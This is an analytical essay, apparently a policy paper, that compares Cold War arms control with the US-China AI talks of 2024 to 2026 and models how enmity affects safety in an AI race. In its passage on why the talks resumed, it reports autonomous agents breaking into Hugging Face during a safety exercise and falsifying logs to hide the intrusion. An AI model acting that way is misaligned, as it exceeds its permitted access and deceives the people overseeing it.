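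In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk-reduction centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange notices of missile tests. Three months later they signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles and, for the first time, let each side inspect the other's missile bases. The new centres handled much of the treaty's paperwork.

### Smallpox and anthrax

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The disease was still killing about two million people a year in the 1960s. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the WHO's intensified campaign from 1967, and the Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. Health workers found the last natural case in Somalia in October 1977. They kept searching, and offered rewards for reports of new cases, before the WHO declared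 smallpox eradicated in 1980.

The smallpox eradication campaign was the most successful cooperation of the Cold War and also the easiest. Neither side had to give up a weapon, Americans gained nothing from a smallpox epidemic in the Soviet Union, and the virus spread regardless of political system. The campaign shows that ideological enemies could work closely together for years, but it is weak evidence of whether they would limit something that gave one of them a military advantage.

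The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a better test. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature, which banned developing, producing and storing biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention had no inspectors, and satellites helped little because a building used to grow anthrax can look like one used to make vaccines. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet leadership had created Biopreparat, a weapons organisation disguised as a civilian drug enterprise, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

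In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in the city after the Soviet collapse. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on one particular day. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, claimed in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union, which had proposed eradicating smallpox, had also produced it by the ton as a weapon.

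While he worked there, Alibek had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The convention gave neither side a way to disprove such suspicions, so a government that kept its promise got little credit for it. Moscow began this enormous violation during the friendliest years of the Cold War, which suggests that warm relations are no substitute for verification.

### Helping an enemy to lock up its weapons

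In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. Schelling's logic implied that the United States should want Soviet weapons to have them too, because a Soviet officer acting alone could destroy an American city. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that Moscow would hear about them.

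In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States sometimes shared nuclear safety technology with other countries and sometimes didn't. He finds that a shared interest isn't enough, because the complexity of the technology also matters. A government can convey a simple idea in a speech, but for a more complex device, engineers have to explain how to build it into a particular warhead. That may reveal how the warhead works, and some of what the engineers know isn't written down. This kind of help requires scientists who have worked together long enough to trust one another.

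American and Russian weapons scientists formed such ties around the end of the Cold War, and in the 1990s they worked together to secure Russian weapons and nuclear material. China also showed interest in American locks in that decade, but Washington refused for fear of giving away secrets. Accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage then ended most contact between American and Chinese laboratories. Better relations with Russia probably explain part of the difference. The effect of the American speech of 1962 is also hard to judge, since Soviet leaders already kept their warheads under very tight control.

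RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the locks as a precedent but cautions that technical help can also improve a rival's capabilities. It suggests that discussing risk-management procedures and incident reporting may be safer. Even those discussions require contact between the two countries. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but official engagement has since stopped, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries met there unofficially in July 2026.

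### What made agreement possible

Five conditions helped to make these agreements possible, though not all of them were present each time.

Mutual vulnerability was one reason the two countries cooperated. In 1946 the Soviet Union couldn't attack American cities with nuclear weapons, and many officials in Washington saw the bomb as an advantage to keep. By the early 1960s both countries could suffer tens of millions of deaths in a day. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb did, so negotiators could argue about inspections without first having to agree that the danger was real.

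A near miss could push governments to act on that general danger. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline, and collisions at sea led the two navies to cooperate. But the test-ban talks began seven years before the Cuban crisis, and no comparable near miss came just before SALT I. Near misses seem to have sped up the adoption of ideas that officials had already worked out, which suggests that preparation in quiet years matters more than it appears to at the time.

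Rough parity mattered only for some kinds of agreement. In 1963 the United States had seven or eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the two still agreed on a hotline and a test ban. They had to be closer to equal before they could agree to freeze their missile numbers, because a government that is far behind won't promise to stay behind, and one that is far ahead sees little reason to stop building. This supports Zaidi and Dafoe's guess about 1946.

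The fourth condition was verification from a distance, mainly by satellite. It let a secretive government accept limits without admitting foreign inspectors, but it also restricted what the limits could cover. The SALT I negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them, even though the warheads were what caused the destruction. Verification is the condition most likely to have been indispensable for arms control, since Moscow largely kept the agreements that Americans could check but violated the biological weapons convention, which they could not check, on a huge scale. When Moscow did break a limit that satellites could monitor, by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, they exposed the violation before the radar was finished.

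Finally, cooperation involved few parties, all of them states. Washington and Moscow owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and the companies and institutes that built them worked to government orders. France and China refused to sign the test ban and tested bombs in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty survived because neither country was strong enough to threaten the superpowers' position.

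Confidence-building measures needed fewer of these conditions than arms control did. A hotline doesn't require equal power or satellite verification, because neither government gives up anything by installing one.

### Did ideology make a difference?

If ideological hostility was the main obstacle, the two governments should have reached more agreements when hostility was low. If the military balance mattered more, they should have agreed to limit the number of weapons after their arsenals became roughly equal. Four periods allow a rough comparison.

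| Period | Ideological hostility | Nuclear balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Rising, but with the wartime alliance a recent memory | American monopoly | No agreement |
| 1963 | High | Large American lead, but both sides vulnerable | Hotline and partial test ban |
| 1972 | Lower | Rough parity | ABM Treaty, SALT I, Incidents at Sea |
| 1979–83 | High again | Rough parity | No new limits in force, but most old ones kept |

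The contrast between 1946 and 1963 suggests that ideology was not the main obstacle to cooperation. On 26 June 1963, six days after the hotline agreement, Kennedy told a crowd in West Berlin that anyone who believed in working with the communists should come and see the city. He was preparing to send negotiators to Moscow, and they initialled the test ban less than a month after the speech.

Relations had improved by 1972, but neither government had changed its ideology. Nixon announced the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, received him anyway. Nuclear parity explains much of this, as does Nixon's visit to Beijing that February, which gave the Soviets a reason to want their own understanding with Washington.

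The period from 1979 to 1983 is the best evidence that hostility mattered. The nuclear balance was roughly what it had been in 1972, and satellites were better. Yet the Senate never approved SALT II, the treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Because Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked senators to set the treaty aside. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and in November the Soviets walked out of talks on missiles in Europe.

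But more than ideology had changed. The Soviets had been deploying new missiles aimed at western Europe, and they walked out of the talks after American missiles arrived there. The two governments also kept up much of their earlier cooperation. They mostly observed SALT II's limits until 1986, although the treaty never took effect, and their naval officers continued to meet every year. In July 1984 they agreed to improve the hotline, as the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* records. Hostility seems to have made new limits much harder to sign while doing less harm to arrangements that soldiers and officials already used.

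Soviet secrecy also affected cooperation. Stalin opposed admitting foreign inspectors, and Khrushchev haggled over three visits a year. A one-party state that controls what its people know has more to fear from foreigners travelling around with instruments than an open society does. Ideology therefore affected how each side could check an agreement, even when it didn't prevent one. Satellites made it possible to check missiles and radars without inspectors, but not laboratories.

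So the military balance and the means of verification explain what the two governments could agree on, and the political mood helps explain when they agreed. Four periods are too few to separate these causes completely.

### The end of New START

New START, the last agreement of this kind, expired on 5 February 2026. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in 2010, and it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine.

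Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told ABC News that both countries had stayed within the numerical limits and that the United States could monitor Russian forces by its own means. In the same report, which WHEE reprinted as *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, a Kremlin aide said that Washington had never officially answered Putin's September 2025 offer to extend the treaty's terms for a year. Donald Trump had initially called the offer a "good idea".

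In January Trump said he wanted a better agreement that included more countries. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that real arms control was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile", according to Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026). China has an estimated 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. Beijing refused to join talks, saying its forces were not on the same level as America's. Equal limits would either allow China to build up to the American number or require the United States and Russia to cut deeply. Under a lower limit, China would have to accept permanent inferiority, which Stalin had refused to do in 1946.

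Medvedev declared that the two countries had no treaty limiting their strategic forces for the first time since 1972. This isn't quite true of offensive weapons, because SALT I expired in 1977 and no replacement came into force until 1994. But for much of that time both governments said they would keep to the agreed limits, and they had the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a similar "handshake deal", under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After those six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives.

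Russia had given up communism more than thirty years earlier, and Trump's White House had disclaimed ideology in foreign policy. The United States and Russia could still destroy each other, had roughly equal arsenals and could watch each other from space. They still lost the treaty, after the war in Ukraine had badly damaged their relations and China's nuclear arsenal had grown too large for Washington to leave out.

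## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

American and Chinese officials or leaders discussed the dangers of AI at five meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. The meetings have produced two statements about human control over weapons, a dialogue, and a plan for a line to report accidents. These confidence-building measures don't limit the AI that either country may build, and neither government has a way to check what the other is doing.

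| Meeting | Result | Who announced it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first exchange of views | Both governments, in separate statements | Everything else |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in the same words | AI that advises the people who decide |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will hold talks on AI | China's foreign ministry | Agenda and date |
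| Washington, September 2026 | A named dialogue and a channel for incidents | The White House; the Chinese account of the talks supports dialogue | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military actions; "joint guardrails" to follow | American officials; the Chinese account has only a general call for human control | What "major" means, and who would check |

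### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI. A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

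The two governments' statements confirm that they wanted to discuss different things. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had sternly objected to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a more charitable explanation of the Chinese behaviour. Washington sent a team led by the National Security Council and the State Department and wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Beijing treated the talks as one pillar of a better relationship, much as it had treated earlier climate talks, so export controls would have seemed a relevant topic to Chinese officials.

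Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Adviser, later wrote in Mint, an Indian newspaper, that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, though the two sides identified risks that needed more work. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan says this sentence took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone would argue for the opposite. Chinese officials were sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it would visibly set China apart from Moscow.

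In Lima, the two leaders agreed only on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of those weapons. Under the agreement, an AI system could still judge whether a radar signal was an incoming missile, or rank the options that a president sees. The United States had already promised more on its own in the 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, in which the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing a president's decision as well as carrying it out. The Lima agreement, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal", therefore required no new commitment from Washington. Its value was that Beijing had endorsed the principle too.

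### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them much more laissez-faire about AI and not very interested. The two governments then went more than two years without an official conversation on AI, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems, including those of governments, banks and hospitals. The Los Angeles Times attributes the new contacts between Washington and Beijing to alarm about Mythos in both capitals. Shortly before Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel with China on AI, like those it already had on other sensitive matters. On 19 May a Chinese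 foreign ministry spokesman, quoted on gov.cn, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI.

Biden's and Xi's officials had already discussed an emergency line in 2023. As with the hotline of 1963, it took a scare for governments to adopt an idea their officials had raised earlier.

Beijing may also have feared that it was falling behind. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Leaders of China's best laboratories had been saying that they lacked computing power, and some thought they might never catch up. Chinese commentators, according to Asia Times (2026), thought instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with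 28 countries in July. Someone who believes either account will suspect that the other side wants to use the talks to make up for falling behind.

Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how official concern about AI safety and mutual suspicion grew together over the summer. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. In July Xi devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety. But when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, Americans argued over whether Chinese developers had copied the abilities of American models by training on their answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. A Chinese government database then listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned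 its staff from using Claude.

That July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Xiao adds that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. Nobody had intended the attack, but if the agents had broken into a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing would have had good reason to think that Washington had ordered it.

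### The dialogue and the incident line

Hours before meeting Xi at the White House on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that the Chinese account of the talks was different. According to that account, Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump agreed that AI concerns the future of humanity and that they should cooperate more.

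The White House published its version late the next day, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. It also announced an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" two months later.

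The Chinese account was mostly about principles and the American one about procedures, so they are compatible, but neither explained how the channel would operate. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

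Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the line would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and each would need technical staff for the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or networks in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

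Suppose an agent that an American company is testing gets into the network of a Shanghai hospital. The company has to notice, which is hard if the agent has altered the logs. It then has to tell the American government, which has to decide that the incident is serious enough to pass on. Chinese officials then have to believe the explanation. An incident line helps only with passing the message between the governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that, for the dialogue as a whole, support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models and define thresholds.

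The Straits Times reported that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, still described the line as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He also expected them to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the line was working, and no use of it was publicly known.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

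Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua does not mention military AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

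The military pledge became public the next day, when Bessent spoke to CNBC. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first describes the pledge as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

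The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. Under the second, a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets for a week. Neither version specifies how much a human has to do, so an officer who approves an AI system's plan after five seconds is as involved as one who spends an hour questioning it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

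The Chinese may have thought that Xi's general phrase covered military AI, or the understanding may have been looser than Bessent suggested. At Lima, the two governments published the same sentence after bargaining over it for a year. There is no common text from Shenzhen, so the Lima agreement is firmer, although it covers much less.

On 20 November, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The day before, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects less to rules than to letting other countries help write them. Xi, by contrast,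 has called for shared international rules and technical standards.

A fourth meeting is due in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the Americans had cut back the G20's agenda and were treating the summit largely as a setting for that meeting. If the military pledge is as solid as Bessent suggested, the two governments could publish it in Miami in words they both accept.

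### Was ideology what held the talks back?

Export controls caused the most obvious trouble in Geneva, and the dispute over them is about power. Xiao advises both governments against imposing sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The US Commerce Department issued its latest chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The leaders still met, but the restrictions may have made it harder to agree on anything detailed. A scholar quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) said Washington now needed to take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had caused.

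Many Americans also regard AI as a race with one winner. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought the United States had to speed up to win.

It is harder to say whether distrust is ideological. Sullivan told the same newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Mark Haas's theory of ideological distance would predict this, but Chinese officials had a simpler reason for suspicion, since the government proposing to discuss shared risks was also trying to keep China from buying the best chips. Some Americans suspect a trap too. They believe China gained too much from joining the World Trade Organization and from its cybersecurity talks with Barack Obama, and they expect Beijing to seek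 concessions by pleading that it is behind in AI.

The two sides also disagreed about the technology. In Sullivan's view, Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, so they found warnings about losing control of it abstract. Scott Kennedy, another CSIS specialist, says the Chinese see several races, including ones to use AI in factories and robots. Remler doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in the most powerful systems as it claims. The gap may be narrowing. Xiao reports that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to talk publicly about such systems and how to release them responsibly.

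Toning down ideological hostility did not by itself bring about AI talks. Biden's officials went to Geneva and negotiated the Lima statement despite his talk of democracy against autocracy. Trump's administration dropped such language but held no official AI talks with China until Mythos alarmed it. Being less ideological may have made it easier for the White House to respond then, but the trade truce had also improved relations. This suggests that ideological hostility was not the main obstacle, though a handful of meetings is not much evidence.

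The American complaint in Geneva about China's misuse of AI came closest to ideology. None of the results announced in 2026 concerns surveillance, censorship or the political values in AI models. "Human control", the phrase both sides like best, can mean control by an elected president or by the general secretary of the Communist Party, so each government can use it without accepting anything about the other's political system.

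Xiao thinks the main obstacles are "less technical than political", and criticises both governments. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's most advanced AI as a threat. Beijing has asked for substantive technical talks but has never published an agenda of its own, so the Americans have to propose most of the topics. Xiao would start with dangers from terrorists and criminals, and suggests that the two governments list critical infrastructure that AI-enabled cyberattacks should never target. Scientists would also need to be able to meet without fearing trouble with their employers or future visas. Each country could first name an emergency contact in the relevant agencies, instead of setting up a full crisis system.

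Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He said the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help as a confidence-building measure.

### The case against signing anything

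*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues for stopping at confidence-building measures. It supports talks, voluntary norms and a crisis channel, but warns that dialogue can gradually lead to binding limits that only one side follows.

R Street gives two examples of arms agreements that failed. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build freely, which R Street argues left the others with navies organised around limits their rival no longer recognised. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly violating it. R Street thinks AI is open to both kinds of failure. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but the number of parameters in an AI model isn't a reliable guide to what it can do, and a research programme that broke a treaty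 could look just like one that obeyed it.

The Soviet example is much stronger than the Japanese one, because a secret violation gives the other side no warning. Japan withdrew publicly, so its rivals had years to respond. The United States had not even built all the ships that the naval treaties allowed it, and Congress's reluctance to pay for ships had held the navy back more than the treaties had.

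R Street also objects that Beijing sent diplomats instead of engineers to the first talks, and that Trump put the Treasury in charge of the American side. Geopolitechs reports that China's science and industry ministries did take part in Geneva, but only in support of the diplomats.

R Street's objection doesn't apply to most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed, because a government loses nothing if it reports an accident and the other side doesn't. It does apply to the military pledge from Shenzhen. That pledge would restrict how the two countries use AI in war, so it is closer to arms control than anything else they have discussed, and satellites can't show whether an officer approved an attack. Generals have their own reasons for wanting to stay in command, so the pledge may be easy to keep at first. It would become harder to keep if one side came to believe that waiting for a human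 decision could lose it a battle.

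## Do the differences make Cold War cooperation a better or a worse precedent for AI?

People who want Washington and Beijing to agree on more than talks and an incident line often appeal to the Cold War. Their argument, set out in full, goes like this:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter ideological enemies, yet they cooperated to avoid destroying each other.
2. Ideology divides the United States and China less than it divided the United States and the Soviet Union.
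3. Ideological enmity is the main obstacle to cooperation of this kind.
4. So Washington and Beijing should find it easier to cooperate on AI than Washington and Moscow found it to cooperate on nuclear weapons.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws the more modest conclusion that rivals can cooperate even on matters tied to strategic competition, citing American and Soviet work on nuclear safety. That conclusion depends only on the claim about the Cold War. The conclusion that cooperation with China should be easier also depends on the claims about ideology, and on the assumption that no other obstacle has grown since.

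### How well do the claims about history and ideology hold up?

The Americans and Soviets cooperated unevenly. They installed a hotline and limited missile launchers, which their satellites could count, but Moscow secretly broke the ban on biological weapons on a huge scale. Their record also looks better than it should because the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. If one of the crises had gone badly, nobody would now cite these agreements as a success, so we can't judge from the outcome how safe they made the world.

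Ideology clearly divides Washington and Beijing less than it divided Washington and Moscow when it comes to exporting ideology. The difference is less clear when it comes to ideological threat, since the Chinese Communist Party still fears liberal ideas. On AI, Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 policy documents from governments and companies in the US and China. Researchers who read both Chinese and English coded the documents line by line and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They left out international declarations to focus on what each side tells its own people. The overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. For example, an American government framework and a Chinese technical standard both want developers to tell users more about how an AI system works.

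Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, one of their main American sources. They quote Vice President JD Vance's later remark that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Two governments can also list the same risks but disagree about what to give up to reduce them. Still, the researchers found no sign that communists and liberals have incompatible ideas of what makes an AI system dangerous.

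### Is ideological enmity the main obstacle?

Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States wants stability while China and Russia want to overturn the status quo, and that these opposing objectives "are what make meaningful arms control impossible". If he is right, attempts to limit AI by treaty will fail until one side changes its aims.

But Trachtenberg's argument is about states' aims, which need not come from ideology. Russia gave up communism decades ago and is still on his list. The Soviet Union also wanted to overturn the status quo, but it still signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I.

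Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain how that was possible. If each side can quickly and reliably detect cheating, neither has to trust the other, and it doesn't matter whether one of them has aggressive aims. They attribute the success of the SALT I talks, after similar American proposals for a missile freeze failed in 1964, to better satellites. The two countries had also come closer to nuclear parity by 1972, which may explain part of the difference, but neither explanation depends on a change of ideology.

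Enmity could still matter earlier in the process. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that verification methods are useful only once both sides are open in principle to a deal. Hostility can prevent that openness, as it seems to have done between 1979 and 1983. So enmity is one obstacle among several, and a model of the AI race helps show how it interacts with the others.

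### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

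A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

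With two teams and both μ and enmity (e) set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. The table shows results calculated from the model's formulas for the same two teams when they know more.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 50% | 0% |
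| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row, which supports the optimists. The effect of information is harder to square with their view, because a leading team has a reason to cut corners if it knows its rival is close behind, and lacks that reason if it doesn't know. Governments that want to exchange information about AI should therefore distinguish information about how to test a model for dangers, which both can use, from information about how far ahead their best laboratory is. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement may need.

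The model has a single winner, whereas *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) calls the idea of one finish line misleading, because the two countries are following different paths to leadership in AI. If several countries can do well, a country loses less by coming second and has less reason to skimp on safety. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might make them.

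e measures how bad a rival's victory would be, whatever the reason. One American official may fear that China would use AI to entrench dictatorship, another that it would take Taiwan, and a third may just hate coming second. All three could have an e of 0.8. An ideological quarrel milder than the Cold War's therefore lowers enmity only to the extent that ideology was causing it. For Chinese leaders, e may be close to 1 even if they have no wish to export their system, because they may think an American victory would end the party's rule.

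### What a safer deal might cost

A government deciding whether to accept a safety agreement has to weigh the danger the deal would remove against the position it would lose. The formula below isn't part of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but it uses the same values for success, disaster and a rival's success. Let p be the chance of catastrophe and w the government's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Then the value of its situation is

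(1 − p)(1 − e(1 − w)).

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the average value of the outcome if catastrophe is avoided, which is 1 minus the product of the chance of losing and how much the government would mind losing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a deal the chance of catastrophe, p, is 0.20 and the government's chance of winning, w, is 0.60. A deal would reduce p to 0.05 but would also reduce w, to either 0.50 or 0.40.

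| Enmity (e) | No deal | Deal with w = 0.50 | Deal with w = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.704 | 0.808 | 0.779 |
| 0.8 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.494 |
| 1.0 | 0.480 | 0.475 | 0.380 |

Without a deal, the formula gives 0.80 − 0.32e. The milder deal gives 0.95 − 0.475e, which is higher unless e exceeds about 0.97, so even a very hostile government should sign it. A deal that cuts w to 0.40 gives 0.95 − 0.57e, which is higher than having no deal only if e is below 0.60. A government with an enmity of 0.8 would accept the first deal and refuse the second, although both make catastrophe equally unlikely.

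If a deal leaves w at 0.60, the second bracket does not change. Any reduction in the chance of catastrophe then makes the deal worth having, even at an enmity of 1. The 1963 hotline was such a deal because it weakened neither side's position.

The government that is behind has an easier decision. Its chance of winning rises when the leader's falls, so it gains twice. The leader, which in AI is usually the United States, is the one that needs persuading. But both governments may think they are being asked to give something up, because Americans expect Beijing to exploit a deal to catch up, and Chinese officials expect Washington to use one to keep them behind.

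High enmity can even make a deal more attractive. The example holds p fixed, but in the race model enmity makes teams less careful. If the chance of catastrophe without a deal is 0.50 at an enmity of 1, having no deal is worth only 0.30, and both deals in the table are better. Two governments that hate each other may therefore gain more from an agreement than two that are merely suspicious, provided they see the danger.

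The governments may not see the danger. A government that put the chance of catastrophe without a deal at 6 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent assumed in the example, would accept the milder deal only if its enmity were below about 0.10. With these numbers, disagreement about the danger does far more to prevent a bargain than any plausible difference in ideology. American and Chinese officials disagreed in this way in Geneva in 2024, when the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as almost theoretical.

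### Promises between governments whose power is changing

The formula also assumes that both sides will keep the deal, which is hard to count on if one is about to become much stronger. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is destructive and expensive and some settlement would almost always leave both better off. His answer is partly that governments misjudge each other because they hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, and partly that they may be unable to commit to a settlement both would prefer.

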